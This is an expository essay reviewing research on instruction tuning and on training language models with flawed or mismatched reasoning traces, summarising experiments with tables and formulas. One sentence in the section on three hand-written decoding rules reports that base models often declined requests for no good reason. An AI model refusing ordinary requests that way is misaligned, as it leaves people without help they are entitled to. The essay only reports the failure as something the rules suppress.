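A model can pass this test and still not answer requests. Suppose that, after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model gives a probability of 0.3 to another request, 0.001 to a good tiramisu recipe and 0.00001 to an explanation of how the US states got their names. The recipe is a hundred times as likely as the explanation, but the model will usually write another request. Suppose training then makes any text that looks like an answer 10,000 times as likely relative to other text, whatever the prompt. The three weights become 0.3, 10 and 0.1, so the recipe has 96% of their total.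 The training taught the model nothing about tiramisu, but it made answers in general more likely, and the model already ranked the recipe above the explanation.

Real training changes parameters that affect all of the model's output, so it won't be this tidy. The ranking test is also easier than it may look, because the other response is usually about a different subject. A model can pass by predicting that words like "mascarpone" follow words like "tiramisu". That ability is enough to keep an answer on its subject, but passing doesn't show that the model can tell a correct recipe from one with a baking error. The test also compares the probabilities of whole responses, which shrink with every added token, so a short reply on the wrong subject can rank above a long one on the right subject. This probably lowers the scores of both base and tuned models.

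*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) measured how well OLMo 2 models track what happens to the things mentioned in a story. Instruction tuning raised their scores on explicit questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It brought no improvement on an implicit test of the same ability, and the one-billion-parameter model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. The tuning had made the models better at expressing the ability in answers but had not strengthened the ability itself. This result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for this skill.

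### Training on a single task

Response-only training still shows the model a wide range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next removed that variety by training each model on one narrow task, with the prompts restored. They again used general requests to compare each model with a copy of the same base model tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Number of examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
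|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| School maths problems with worked solutions | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems, from their titles | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code, from short requests | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes, from the names of dishes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games, from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every task except chess produced a large gain. The order of the tasks is less reliable, since recipes did worse than code with one model and much better with the other, and the datasets differ in size. Maths came first with both models, perhaps because its solutions are mostly ordinary sentences that work towards an answer.

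When asked how the US states got their names, a model tuned only on recipes began with a hyphen, as every recipe in its training data did, but then gave a fairly coherent answer about the states. The models' inductive bias evidently favoured answering the prompt over always writing a recipe.

The answers were not always correct. One single-task model wrongly said that Kentucky was named after a Colonel James Kent. The answer is on topic but low in quality, and nothing in code, poems or recipes would have taught the model the true origin of the name.

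### Where the training task shows through

Narrow training still affects the style of a model's answers. Each solution in the maths dataset ends with four hash signs and the final number, such as "#### 72", and the maths-tuned model often ended answers to unrelated questions in the same way. Hewitt and colleagues measured how closely each of LIMA's prompts resembled the maths prompts, and how closely the model's answer resembled the maths solutions. Answers to prompts that were very similar to school maths problems used the dataset's style and notation throughout. Answers to most other prompts showed little of the maths style apart from the ending.

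The ending may have spread so widely because it is tied to stopping. A question about state names strongly affects which words belong in the middle of the answer but has little effect on how the answer should end, so there is less to override a habit learned from maths.

The effect can fail, as it did for models tuned on chess games, which answered almost every prompt with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because chess games start in so few ways, very often with "1. e4". Training can then make that opening almost certain whatever the prompt contains. Recipes all start with a hyphen too, but a list about any subject can follow a hyphen, whereas hardly anything except chess follows "1. e4".

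The players' ratings in the chess data also reveal very little about their moves, so the model may learn to ignore the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because response-only training has no link between prompt and response either, and it works. However, LIMA's responses begin in many different ways, so the model can't settle on one opening for all of them. The chess prompts also aren't written as requests. The experiment didn't vary these features separately, so the predictable opening is only the most likely cause.

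A model tuned for one task may still do others, so Hewitt and colleagues advise developers to test it as thoroughly as they would a general-purpose chatbot before release. Narrow training can also change how a model behaves outside its task, which is another reason to test broadly.

### Three rules in place of training

If so many kinds of training produce the same behaviour, the change they make to the base model may be simple. The token counts by Lin and colleagues left open how hard it is to find and change the tokens that a base model gets wrong, so Hewitt and colleagues tried to do it by hand. They multiplied the probabilities of Llama-2-7B by those of a small set of rules:

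$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. The rules give every token a score $s$, and $p_{\text{rules}}$ is proportional to $e^s$. A token with score $s$ therefore becomes $e^s$ times as likely relative to tokens with a score of zero. The rules are:

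- **Stopping.** The score of the token that ends the response rises by 0.06 with each token written. After 50 tokens, this makes stopping about 20 times as likely as in the base model, and after 100 tokens about 400 times.
- **Fixed changes to 15 tokens.** The word "I" has a score of −5, which divides its relative probability by about 150, and "should" has −6. Base models often used such words to decline requests for no good reason. Characters from the formatting markers also have negative scores, while list symbols, headings, line breaks and exclamation marks have +1.
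- **Avoiding repetition.** Any token that has already appeared has a score of −1.5, which reduces its relative probability to 22% of what it was.

Suppose the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.3 as the first word of its answer and "The" a probability of 0.1. The rules reduce the weight of "I" to about 0.002 and leave "The" at 0.1. In the experiments, the model always produced the most probable token, so the answer would begin with "The" instead, and everything after it would change as well.

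With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B, about the same as after training on maths problems. Removing the stopping rule reduced the win rate to 10.4%, removing the repetition rule to 14.3%, and removing the 15 fixed changes to 16.3%. The large effect of the stopping rule suggests that many of the base model's failures come from not ending its responses at the right point.

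None of the rules depends on the prompt's meaning, but one depends on its wording. The paper describes the repetition penalty as covering the response, but the code in its appendix also includes the prompt's tokens, which would make the model less likely to repeat the request. Even with this penalty, the model had to rely on its pretraining to produce a relevant answer.

The answers often stayed on the subject without answering the question. When asked about state names, the model gave general facts about the United States, and when asked for actors who started on Broadway, it listed shows and films. The equal win rate shows that rules this simple are enough to reach that level, at least for Llama-2-7B, the only model on which the team tried them. It doesn't prove that single-task training works in the same way.

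### Stripped and misleading instructions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, had already questioned how much models learn from the instructions in their training data. They used a later version of Natural Instructions with over 800 English tasks. Each prompt contains a task definition, one or two worked examples and the input. Their main model was T5-large (770 million parameters).

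In one experiment they removed the meaning from the task definitions, leaving only the list of permitted labels for classification tasks and nothing for tasks that require writing text. Models trained and tested with these stripped prompts did almost as well as models trained and tested with the full ones. But the stripped prompts still included worked examples, and a model could often infer the task from them.

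Another experiment kept the definitions but replaced the correct worked examples with misleading ones, whose outputs had the right format but were wrong for their inputs. With up to about 50 training examples per task, models trained with misleading worked examples did almost as well as those trained with correct ones. With 200 per task, the models trained with correct worked examples did slightly better. In these comparisons, the test prompts contained correct worked examples. All the models did worse when the test prompts contained misleading ones, so they did use the worked examples in their prompts.

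Kung and Peng then examined where the gains on classification tasks came from. The untuned model produced a permitted label only 27% of the time and the right one about 13% of the time. Training on a single example per task raised these figures to 97% and 43%. But picking a permitted label at random would be right 42.6% of the time, so almost the whole gain could have come from learning to reply with a permitted label. With 200 examples per task, accuracy rose to 52%, still not much better than guessing.

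This shows that a model can gain a lot on a benchmark by learning the form of the answer, without using the instruction. In this respect, classification tests are a poor measure of topical focus. This doesn't explain the results on open-ended requests, because random guessing will not produce an omelette recipe and the judges in the other experiments compared whole answers.

Some models also depend on the instructions more than others. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA lost only about three points when Kung and Peng trained and tested it with stripped definitions. Alpaca, which had already been trained on varied requests, depended much more on the full definitions. Without further training, its score on writing tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when the definitions were missing.

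A more recent experiment damaged the instructions instead of removing their meaning. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words in the instructions of about 123,000 training examples. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 74.3% on the knowledge test MMLU before tuning, and the same after training on either intact or damaged instructions, so MMLU could hardly have shown a difference between them. On school maths, the model scored 79.9% without tuning, 80.6% with intact instructions and 80.0% with damaged ones. These results are compatible with the idea that exact instructions matter little, but they are weak evidence for it.

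### Had the base models already seen instruction data?

These results would be much less surprising if the base models had seen instruction data during pretraining, because they would already have had instruction tuning and almost any further training might have brought the behaviour back. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama-2-7B. They included OLMo-7B because its developers had not intentionally put instruction data into its pretraining, and both response-only and single-task training produced instruction following in that model too.

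An and colleagues also repeated their response-only experiment with OLMo-7B, and the response-tuned model won 37% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned copy. Hewitt and colleagues report 43.7% in their main results, but a caption in their appendix gives 36%. All three figures are far above the untuned model's 4.7%.

OLMo-7B is a control only for deliberately added instruction data. Ordinary web text also contains many questions followed by answers, and An and colleagues suggest that models learn how answers relate to questions from sources such as Stack Exchange. If so, the base model has seen something like instruction data. This explains the effect but doesn't undermine it, because a developer still gets a model that needs very little further training to answer requests.

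The objection is stronger for newer base models. Olmo 3 was trained on instruction data before its supervised stage, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports the same of a growing number of mainstream models. *OctoThinker* (2025) gives a reason for the practice, having found that a mixture with just 1% instruction data improved the results of later reinforcement learning. Repeating the single-task experiment on such a model would reveal little about what a model can learn from ordinary text.

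Models trained only on old text provide a better check. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913. The training text included some later material, mostly from journals and other series that began before the cutoff, but it can have contained almost no chatbot conversations. The team then tuned the model on 1,030 examples, nearly all with responses built from the wording of old documents.

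The tuned TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model that had learned from modern chatbots' answers, on 376 requests that a model of that period could plausibly answer. When asked about events before its cutoff, it gave correct information about 20.5% of them, up from 6.1% for the base model. On a test of explicit constraints, such as a required length or format, it did significantly worse than a larger historical model with more extensive tuning.

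So about a thousand examples can teach a model to answer requests, even if it has never read a chatbot conversation. But Luo and colleagues trained on prompts paired with responses, and a modern model had written the prompts, so their result doesn't show that responses alone would have been enough. A model could also learn how questions and answers fit together from the catechisms, dialogues and parliamentary debates in old books.

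### What off-topic data leaves out

After training on maths or poetry, Llama-2-7B still lost about three in four comparisons, as did the version with three rules, even though they were compared with only the same small model tuned on about a thousand examples. Off-topic data can bring a base model most of the way from ignoring requests to addressing them, but a modest amount of suitable data still produces clearly better answers.

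A model trained with prompts does better than a response-only model partly because it more often matches the form of its answer to the request. An and colleagues read cases in which judges preferred the model trained with prompts and found that it often chose a more suitable format. A response-only model has learned that answers can be lists, essays or single sentences, but it has to rely on pretraining to choose the form that suits a request.

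Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, offer a way to measure how much an example can teach about this. They separate the prompt into an instruction $i$ and the material $x$ that it applies to, such as a passage to summarise. A language model then writes $K$ other instructions that someone might give for the same material, without seeing the response $r$. The score is:

$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid i, x)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(r \mid i_k, x)}$$

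This score compares one response under several instructions, unlike the ranking test, which compares two responses to one prompt. A short summary of a passage might score near zero, because it would also be a good reply to "What is this passage about?". A French translation would score high, because few other instructions would lead to it. Kadasi and colleagues report that selecting high-scoring examples improved models with about a billion parameters or fewer when the training budget was small. Their benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, so it isn't clear that the same examples would improve open-ended answers.

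Another historical model still had room to improve at following instructions after its first round of tuning. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, pretrained a 13-billion-parameter model on text from before 1931, then tuned it on pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. In a second stage, they gave it varied tasks, such as summarising documents and holding longer conversations, and trained it on a modern model's preferences among its answers. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during this stage. Because the second stage introduced both the new tasks and the modern model's feedback, the gain can't be credited to better prompt coverage alone.

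## How flawed examples teach step-by-step reasoning

A model can learn to answer requests by training on recipes and poems, even though these aren't the tasks the developer cares about. Cheap reasoning data often covers the right problems but contains mistakes in the solutions. Developers usually discard such solutions by rejection sampling, as the Olmo 3 team did with code that failed its tests, but recent experiments suggest that a student model could learn a good deal from them.

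In one school maths problem, someone divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags, and one bag tears and loses half its contents. A language model's trace correctly calculates that each bag held 6 kilos, that 3 kilos spilled and that 3 remain in the torn bag. It then counts the undamaged bags as holding 3 kilos each and gives 12 kilos as the total left instead of 21. A filter that checks only the final answer would discard the whole trace, including the correct steps.

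Such a trace may teach a student to write out steps before answering, to take steps that follow from the problem, or to give a particular answer. The sugar trace shows its steps, and most of them are sound, but its final answer is wrong. Its value as training data therefore depends on which of the three the student learns.

### Wrong traces compared with human solutions

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small base models only on reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers. The teacher model, Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, generated 64 solutions to each training problem, and a program sorted them by final answer. The team then picked one correct and one wrong trace per problem, when available. For comparison, they also trained the models on human-written solutions.

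They used four collections of problems:

- **MATH** has 7,500 competition problems with human solutions. The teacher supplied 5,809 correct traces and 6,076 wrong ones.
- **GSM8K** has school-level word problems. The teacher got so few wrong that the comparison used only 594 examples of each kind.
- **Countdown** asks for a sum that reaches a target from three or four given numbers. It has no human solutions, and the team used 7,131 traces of each kind.
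- **MBPP** has short Python programming tasks. Here, a wrong solution is code that runs but fails at least one test. Each set had 354 examples.

The table shows the best test accuracy that each model reached during training, in per cent.

| Test | Student | Human solutions | Wrong traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
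| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |

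Wrong traces beat human solutions in seven of the nine comparisons. Both exceptions involve Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of the MATH problems and 69% of the GSM8K problems without training, so it had little to gain.

The human solutions were a weak baseline, however, because training on them led to MATH scores no higher than those from putting four worked examples in the prompt. With the four examples and no additional training, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 19%. Each model got the same score after training on thousands of human solutions.

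Reporting the best score reached during training also inflates the results, especially for erratic training runs, because it uses the test itself to decide when to stop. Llama's best MATH score was higher with wrong traces than with human solutions, but its average during training was lower (15% against 17%). The advantage of wrong traces is more reliable for Gemma-2-2B, which averaged 18.3% with them and 16.2% with human solutions over five repeated runs, although this is a difference of only about ten problems on a test of 500.

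The Countdown results show most clearly that correctness still matters. With four worked examples and no training, the three models scored 6%, 16% and 9%. Training on wrong traces raised these scores by 5 to 10 percentage points, while training on correct traces raised them by 22 to 30. A Countdown solution has to reach an exact target, so a trace that misses it may never show a successful search.

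On GSM8K, students trained on wrong traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, but the two sets covered different problems. The wrong traces could only come from problems that the teacher sometimes failed, while the correct ones were a random sample. Harder problems may have taught the students more and made up for the errors.

### Rewriting good solutions and breaking them

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations for why training on incorrect reasoning traces works. The traces are closer than human solutions to what the student model would write itself, and many of their steps are sound. The team tested each explanation separately.

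To test model fit, Gemma-2-27B-IT was used to rewrite the human solutions in its own words while keeping the same logic and final answers. On MATH, the rewritten solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's best score from 17% to 20%. They raised the larger Gemma-2-9B's from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with the teacher's correct traces. On MBPP, they improved all three students, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 28% to 46%.

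Changing the writing produced these gains, but better fit may not be the reason. Perplexity fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change for gains of this size. In one example from the paper, the rewritten solution also states the formula for the area of a circle and ends with a standard final-answer line, while the human version does neither. Added detail or a more consistent format could explain part of the improvement.

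To test how much correct steps matter, the researchers had the same teacher model write solutions that were wrong throughout. One problem says that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many lemons make 4 gallons. The correct answer is 3. The flawed trace divides 24 by 32, multiplies by the square root of 24, then by 4, divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 lemons. It looks like a worked solution, but the steps after the first division have nothing to do with the problem.

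They trained Gemma-2-2B on a mix of such traces and the teacher's correct ones. In the table, starting loss is the model's loss on the traces when training starts, so a lower figure means a better fit.

| Training data | Best MATH accuracy | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Correct traces | 23% | 0.57 |
| Ordinary wrong traces | 19% | 0.58 |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
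| 50% deliberately flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

The model scored 19% after training on ordinary wrong traces but only 8% after training on the fully flawed set, even though every trace in both sets ends in a wrong answer and the starting losses are almost equal. The gap most likely comes from the sound steps in the ordinary wrong traces. The untrained model had scored 12% without worked examples, so learning to write nonsensical steps lowered its score.

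Chandra and colleagues also read a small sample of traces by two teachers. Of 20 traces with wrong answers, 13 had only minor problems. Of 20 with correct answers, 6 had faulty reasoning. In one of these six, a student must choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. The trace counts each of the three programmes with both maths courses three times and omits the six with only one, so it still reaches the correct total of nine. Rejection sampling would keep this trace and discard the one about the sugar.

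### Local slips and errors that spread

Two mistakes of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, distinguish static noise, which changes what a trace says at one point but leaves the later steps alone, from dynamic noise, which enters the calculation itself and affects everything after it. Adding 47 and 85 gives a simple example of each:

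| Step | Correct trace | Local slip | Error that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the units | 7 + 5 = 12 | 7 + 5 = **22** | 7 + 5 = **22** |
| Write and carry | write 2, carry 1 | write 2, carry 1 | write 2, carry **2** |
| Add the tens | 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 | 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 | 4 + 8 + **2** = **14** |
| Result | 132 | 132 | **142** |

In the trace with the local slip, one line is wrong and the rest show how to add. In the other trace, the same mistake leads to a wrong carry, sum and result. The later steps there are consistent with the steps before them but not with the original problem.

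Havrilla and Iyer trained Pythia-410m, a small language model, on 20,000 program-generated step-by-step solutions for each task. The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every solution had been randomly changed, but it failed at 90%. When they trained it on answers without steps, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted examples, so writing out the steps made training much more tolerant of errors.

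A little arithmetic shows how a model can learn from such damaged text. Suppose that each digit has a probability $c$ of being replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9. The replacement will be the right digit one time in ten, so across many traces

$$P(\text{right digit}) = (1-c) + \frac{c}{10}, \qquad P(\text{each wrong digit}) = \frac{c}{10}$$

With $c = 0.7$, the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7% of the time. A model minimises its loss by matching these frequencies. If it then always writes the most likely digit, it will write the right one even though most of the digits it saw were random, because the errors are spread across nine wrong digits. The same reasoning suggests that consistent errors are more dangerous, since the model can learn them as a rule.

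This calculation assumes that the model can tell which digit should come next, but the earlier steps it relies on are damaged too. Training failed at $c = 0.9$, even though the right digit was still about twice as likely as any other. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that the model draws on several earlier steps at once, so the intact ones outweigh a damaged one. With enough damage, too few intact steps remain for this to work.

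An error that spreads removes this protection, because the later steps agree with it. Training failed on all tasks when the chance of such an error was above 50% for each new number in the calculation. On the median-finding task, the model could no longer reliably divide by two when that chance was above 30%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for local slips. If each trace had ten intermediate numbers, a 30% chance of error for each number would leave only about 3% of traces without an error. The spreading errors also made some traces much longer, which may have caused part of the harm.

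The mistake in the sugar trace is in the last step, so no later steps build on it. The same mistake in the first step would have harmed the student far more, but a filter that checks only the final answer treats both cases the same.

### Connections between steps

Arithmetic traces follow a fixed procedure, whereas recent reasoning models try an approach, check it, and often go back and try another. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model learns more from the content of the steps or from how they connect. They took 4,618 correct traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in various ways, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. They also trained it on an equal number of traces with wrong answers. The scores below are averages over four maths tests.

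| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| No sentences with words like "wait" | 63.0% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other traces | 44.5% |

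The paper gives the untrained model's average as both 56.7% and 54.2%, but only 54.2% matches the mean of its four scores. Measured from 54.2%, training on traces with wrong answers produced about three-quarters of the gain from training on correct ones, while shuffling all the steps removed most of that gain.

The model trained on fully shuffled traces learned to write out steps but not to reason soundly. It wrote long responses full of phrases associated with careful thought, and more than 92% of the responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also referred to calculations it had never made.

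Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The second claim is too strong, because replacing every digit with a random one changes the content, and it left the model able to solve almost nothing. Inserting steps from other traces also introduces the wrong content, so that experiment doesn't test structure alone. Moderate damage to structure or content did about the same harm. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered the score by 4.0 points, and randomising 70% of the digits lowered it by 4.3. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a student model can learn from examples with many mistakes within steps if the steps still connect.

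The team also trained the model on short, conventional solutions from NuminaMath, a large collection of maths problems. Its MATH score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%, whereas long traces with wrong final answers had raised it to 88.6%. The model could already solve most of these problems, so it had more to gain from examples of trying and checking than from more finished solutions.

### What filtering by the final answer removes

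Small reasoning datasets usually combine careful selection with strict filtering. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists s1K, which has about a thousand examples, among the curated sets of machine-written traces that can train a reasoning model without reinforcement learning. LIMO, with 817 solutions, is a similar dataset. Because the developers of these datasets chose the problems and traces together, their success doesn't show that every trace has to be correct.

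*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that filtering a small set of reasoning traces for correct answers lowered scores. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on the AIME 2025 competition and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another maths contest. Training on only the 421 traces with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. The filter mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems, so rejection sampling can narrow prompt coverage while it raises quality. The filtered set was also less than half the size, so the comparison doesn't show that wrong traces are as good as right ones.

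A larger experiment used closer to equal numbers of correct and wrong traces. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-4B write 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems, which produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Student models trained only on the wrong traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on the correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much. The result held on average across several models and two versions of the training objective. The wrong set was slightly larger and presumably leaned towards harder problems, which would have helped the students trained on it.

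The students didn't simply memorise the wrong answers. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on its training problems. It got about 13% right before training, 34.6% after training on wrong traces alone, and 36.4% after training on correct traces. If the teacher's wrong answers to a problem varied between attempts, no single one would have been easy to learn.

In another test, the researchers found that training a student on problems it could already solve at least seven times out of eight still improved its scores on other problems. They concluded that long traces mainly teach a model to organise knowledge it already has into sustained, step-by-step work. This conclusion is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it may explain why the Countdown results differed. The Countdown students could solve almost nothing without help, and wrong traces brought them only about a quarter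 to a third of the improvement that correct ones did. Learning to use skills at length can help a student that already has most of them, but a student needs correct examples to learn a skill it lacks.

Wrong traces may even work better than correct ones outside the subject of the training data. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths traces by a larger Qwen model. Training on correct traces and training on wrong ones gave the same average score in maths, 53.5%, but on tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on wrong traces scored 66.2%, compared with 51.4% for the one trained on correct traces. The team suggests that mistakes are more varied than correct solutions, which makes the model less likely to learn narrow shortcuts.

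When another language model sorted the 3,660 supposedly wrong maths traces by type of error, it put 2,599 under "Evaluation System", a category separate from errors of calculation, logic or understanding. If that label refers to problems with the automatic marking, much of the reasoning could have been right.

Developers can correct a flawed trace instead of keeping or discarding all of it. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a method that finds the first error in a trace and trains the model only on a correction at that point. For the sugar problem, this would mean changing the contents of the undamaged bags and leaving the earlier steps alone. The paper reports that models trained this way more reliably followed instructions about how to reason than models trained on full traces did, and largely kept their other skills. The method requires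 a person or program to find the mistake.

### Steps that belong to another problem

In all these experiments except the most heavily damaged versions, the traces were still related to their problems. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) removed that connection in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used iGSM, a program that generates school-style maths problems and can check every step of a solution. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of organs each manatee has, and the solver must find the total number of organs.

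The team trained small models (124 million parameters each) from scratch on problems that took up to 15 operations. For one model, they paired each problem with the trace of an unrelated problem but kept the correct answer to the original problem. This reverses *Shape of Thought*, where the answers were wrong but many steps were sound. For other models, they either shuffled the tokens in the opening sentences of each trace into nonsense or left out the trace.

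| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces answered 82% of familiar problems correctly but never wrote a valid trace. It had learned to write steps, but they had no bearing on its answers. Most of its success came from short problems, which it could evidently solve without useful steps. It solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen. On problems beyond its training range, it scored hardly better than the roughly 15% a program would get by always answering zero.

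The last row shows that the model trained without any traces did better on familiar problems than the one trained on swapped traces. The 82% therefore shows only that a model can learn to answer many short problems despite irrelevant steps, not that those steps help.

The scrambled traces were also never valid, since each began with an unreadable block, but they gave a very different result. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model got 75% of the fifteen-operation problems right, three times as many as the model without traces. The remaining sentences still carried out part of the calculation in order, so a trace can fail a strict check and still contain steps needed to solve longer problems.

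An earlier study of mazes, *Beyond Semantics* (2025), found more benefit in swapped traces, with models trained entirely on them matching or outperforming models trained on correct traces. Swapping only some of the traces made the models worse, and accuracy recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. Havrilla and Iyer saw a similar pattern when they deleted lines from addition traces. Accuracy was lowest, at about 60%, when they removed three-quarters of the lines at random, and rose to 91% when they removed every line. In both cases, traces with an inconsistent form seem to have been harder to learn from than traces with a consistent form but no useful steps.

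Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the mazes and the maths problems are hard for different reasons. An unfamiliar maze had a new layout on a grid of the same size, while a harder maths problem needed more calculations, each depending on the one before. A model can do only a limited number of these calculations internally. Beyond that, it has to write down intermediate results, and the written steps have to be sound.

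The model trained only on valid traces still reached some correct answers through invalid reasoning. Its traces were invalid for 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces contained no arithmetic error and could be identified only by checking them against the problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantity. If a developer used this model to generate training data for another model from problems this hard, and kept every trace with a correct answer, almost a third of the examples would be flawed.

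## How closeness to the model's own writing affects training

Model fit may partly explain why Chandra and colleagues' small models usually learned more from a teacher's wrong traces than from correct human solutions. If so, a plain answer in a familiar style could be better training data than an excellent one in an unfamiliar style, and examples written by people would have a hidden disadvantage, since human writing tends to fit worst. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct predicted different answers to the questions in the Databricks dataset. Its median perplexity was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers by other models of similar size, and 7.04 on the human answers.

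### Why a good response can be costly to learn from

Suppose a student model is starting a tiramisu recipe. It gives "Beat" a probability of 1/2 as the first word, "Whisk" 1/4 and "Take" 1/16, but the chef's recipe in the training data begins with "Take". A training step raises the score of "Take" in proportion to 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94, and lowers the scores of the other words in proportion to their probabilities, 0.5 for "Beat" and 0.25 for "Whisk". The student becomes less likely to start with "Beat" or "Whisk", even though they were just as good as "Take".

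Further on, the chef writes "chill" where the student expected "bake". If "chill" also had a probability of 1/16, the push is equally strong, but this time the student learns that tiramisu is chilled rather than baked. Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that supervised tuning doesn't distinguish between these cases. An improbable token may carry information the model lacks, reflect a difference in style, or be a mistake.

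Training on one token also affects the predictions of other tokens, because every prediction depends on the same parameters. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) measures this during reinforcement learning, where a training step should make every token of a successful response more probable. Slightly fewer than half of the tokens that already had a probability above 0.75 became more probable, apparently because the large updates from improbable tokens outweighed the small updates from probable ones. Supervised tuning has the same imbalance between large and small updates, though the measurement doesn't show how much harm the imbalance does there.

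Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation more directly in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. They tuned models on human solutions but excluded from the objective every token the model had given a probability below 0.4, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the text. They also tried solutions the model had rewritten in its own words, and correct solutions it had written itself. The table shows how much Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores changed, as a percentage of its scores before training.

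| Training responses | MATH, after training on MATH | Other tasks | MBPP, after training on MBPP | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | −17.8% | −14.1% | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Human solutions without improbable tokens | +6.4% | −0.3% | +3.2% | −0.2% |
| Human solutions in the model's words | +4.8% | −1.1% | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| The model's own correct solutions | +9.6% | +0.3% | +1.6% | +3.1% |

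Training on human solutions made the model worse even at the task it was being trained on. The first two rows use the same text, so the improbable tokens must have caused most of the decline. However, leaving them out also removes the largest updates, and Wu and colleagues link the protection this gives to smaller changes in the model's parameters. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so it may have had little to gain from the human solutions.

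### Choosing the response that fits best

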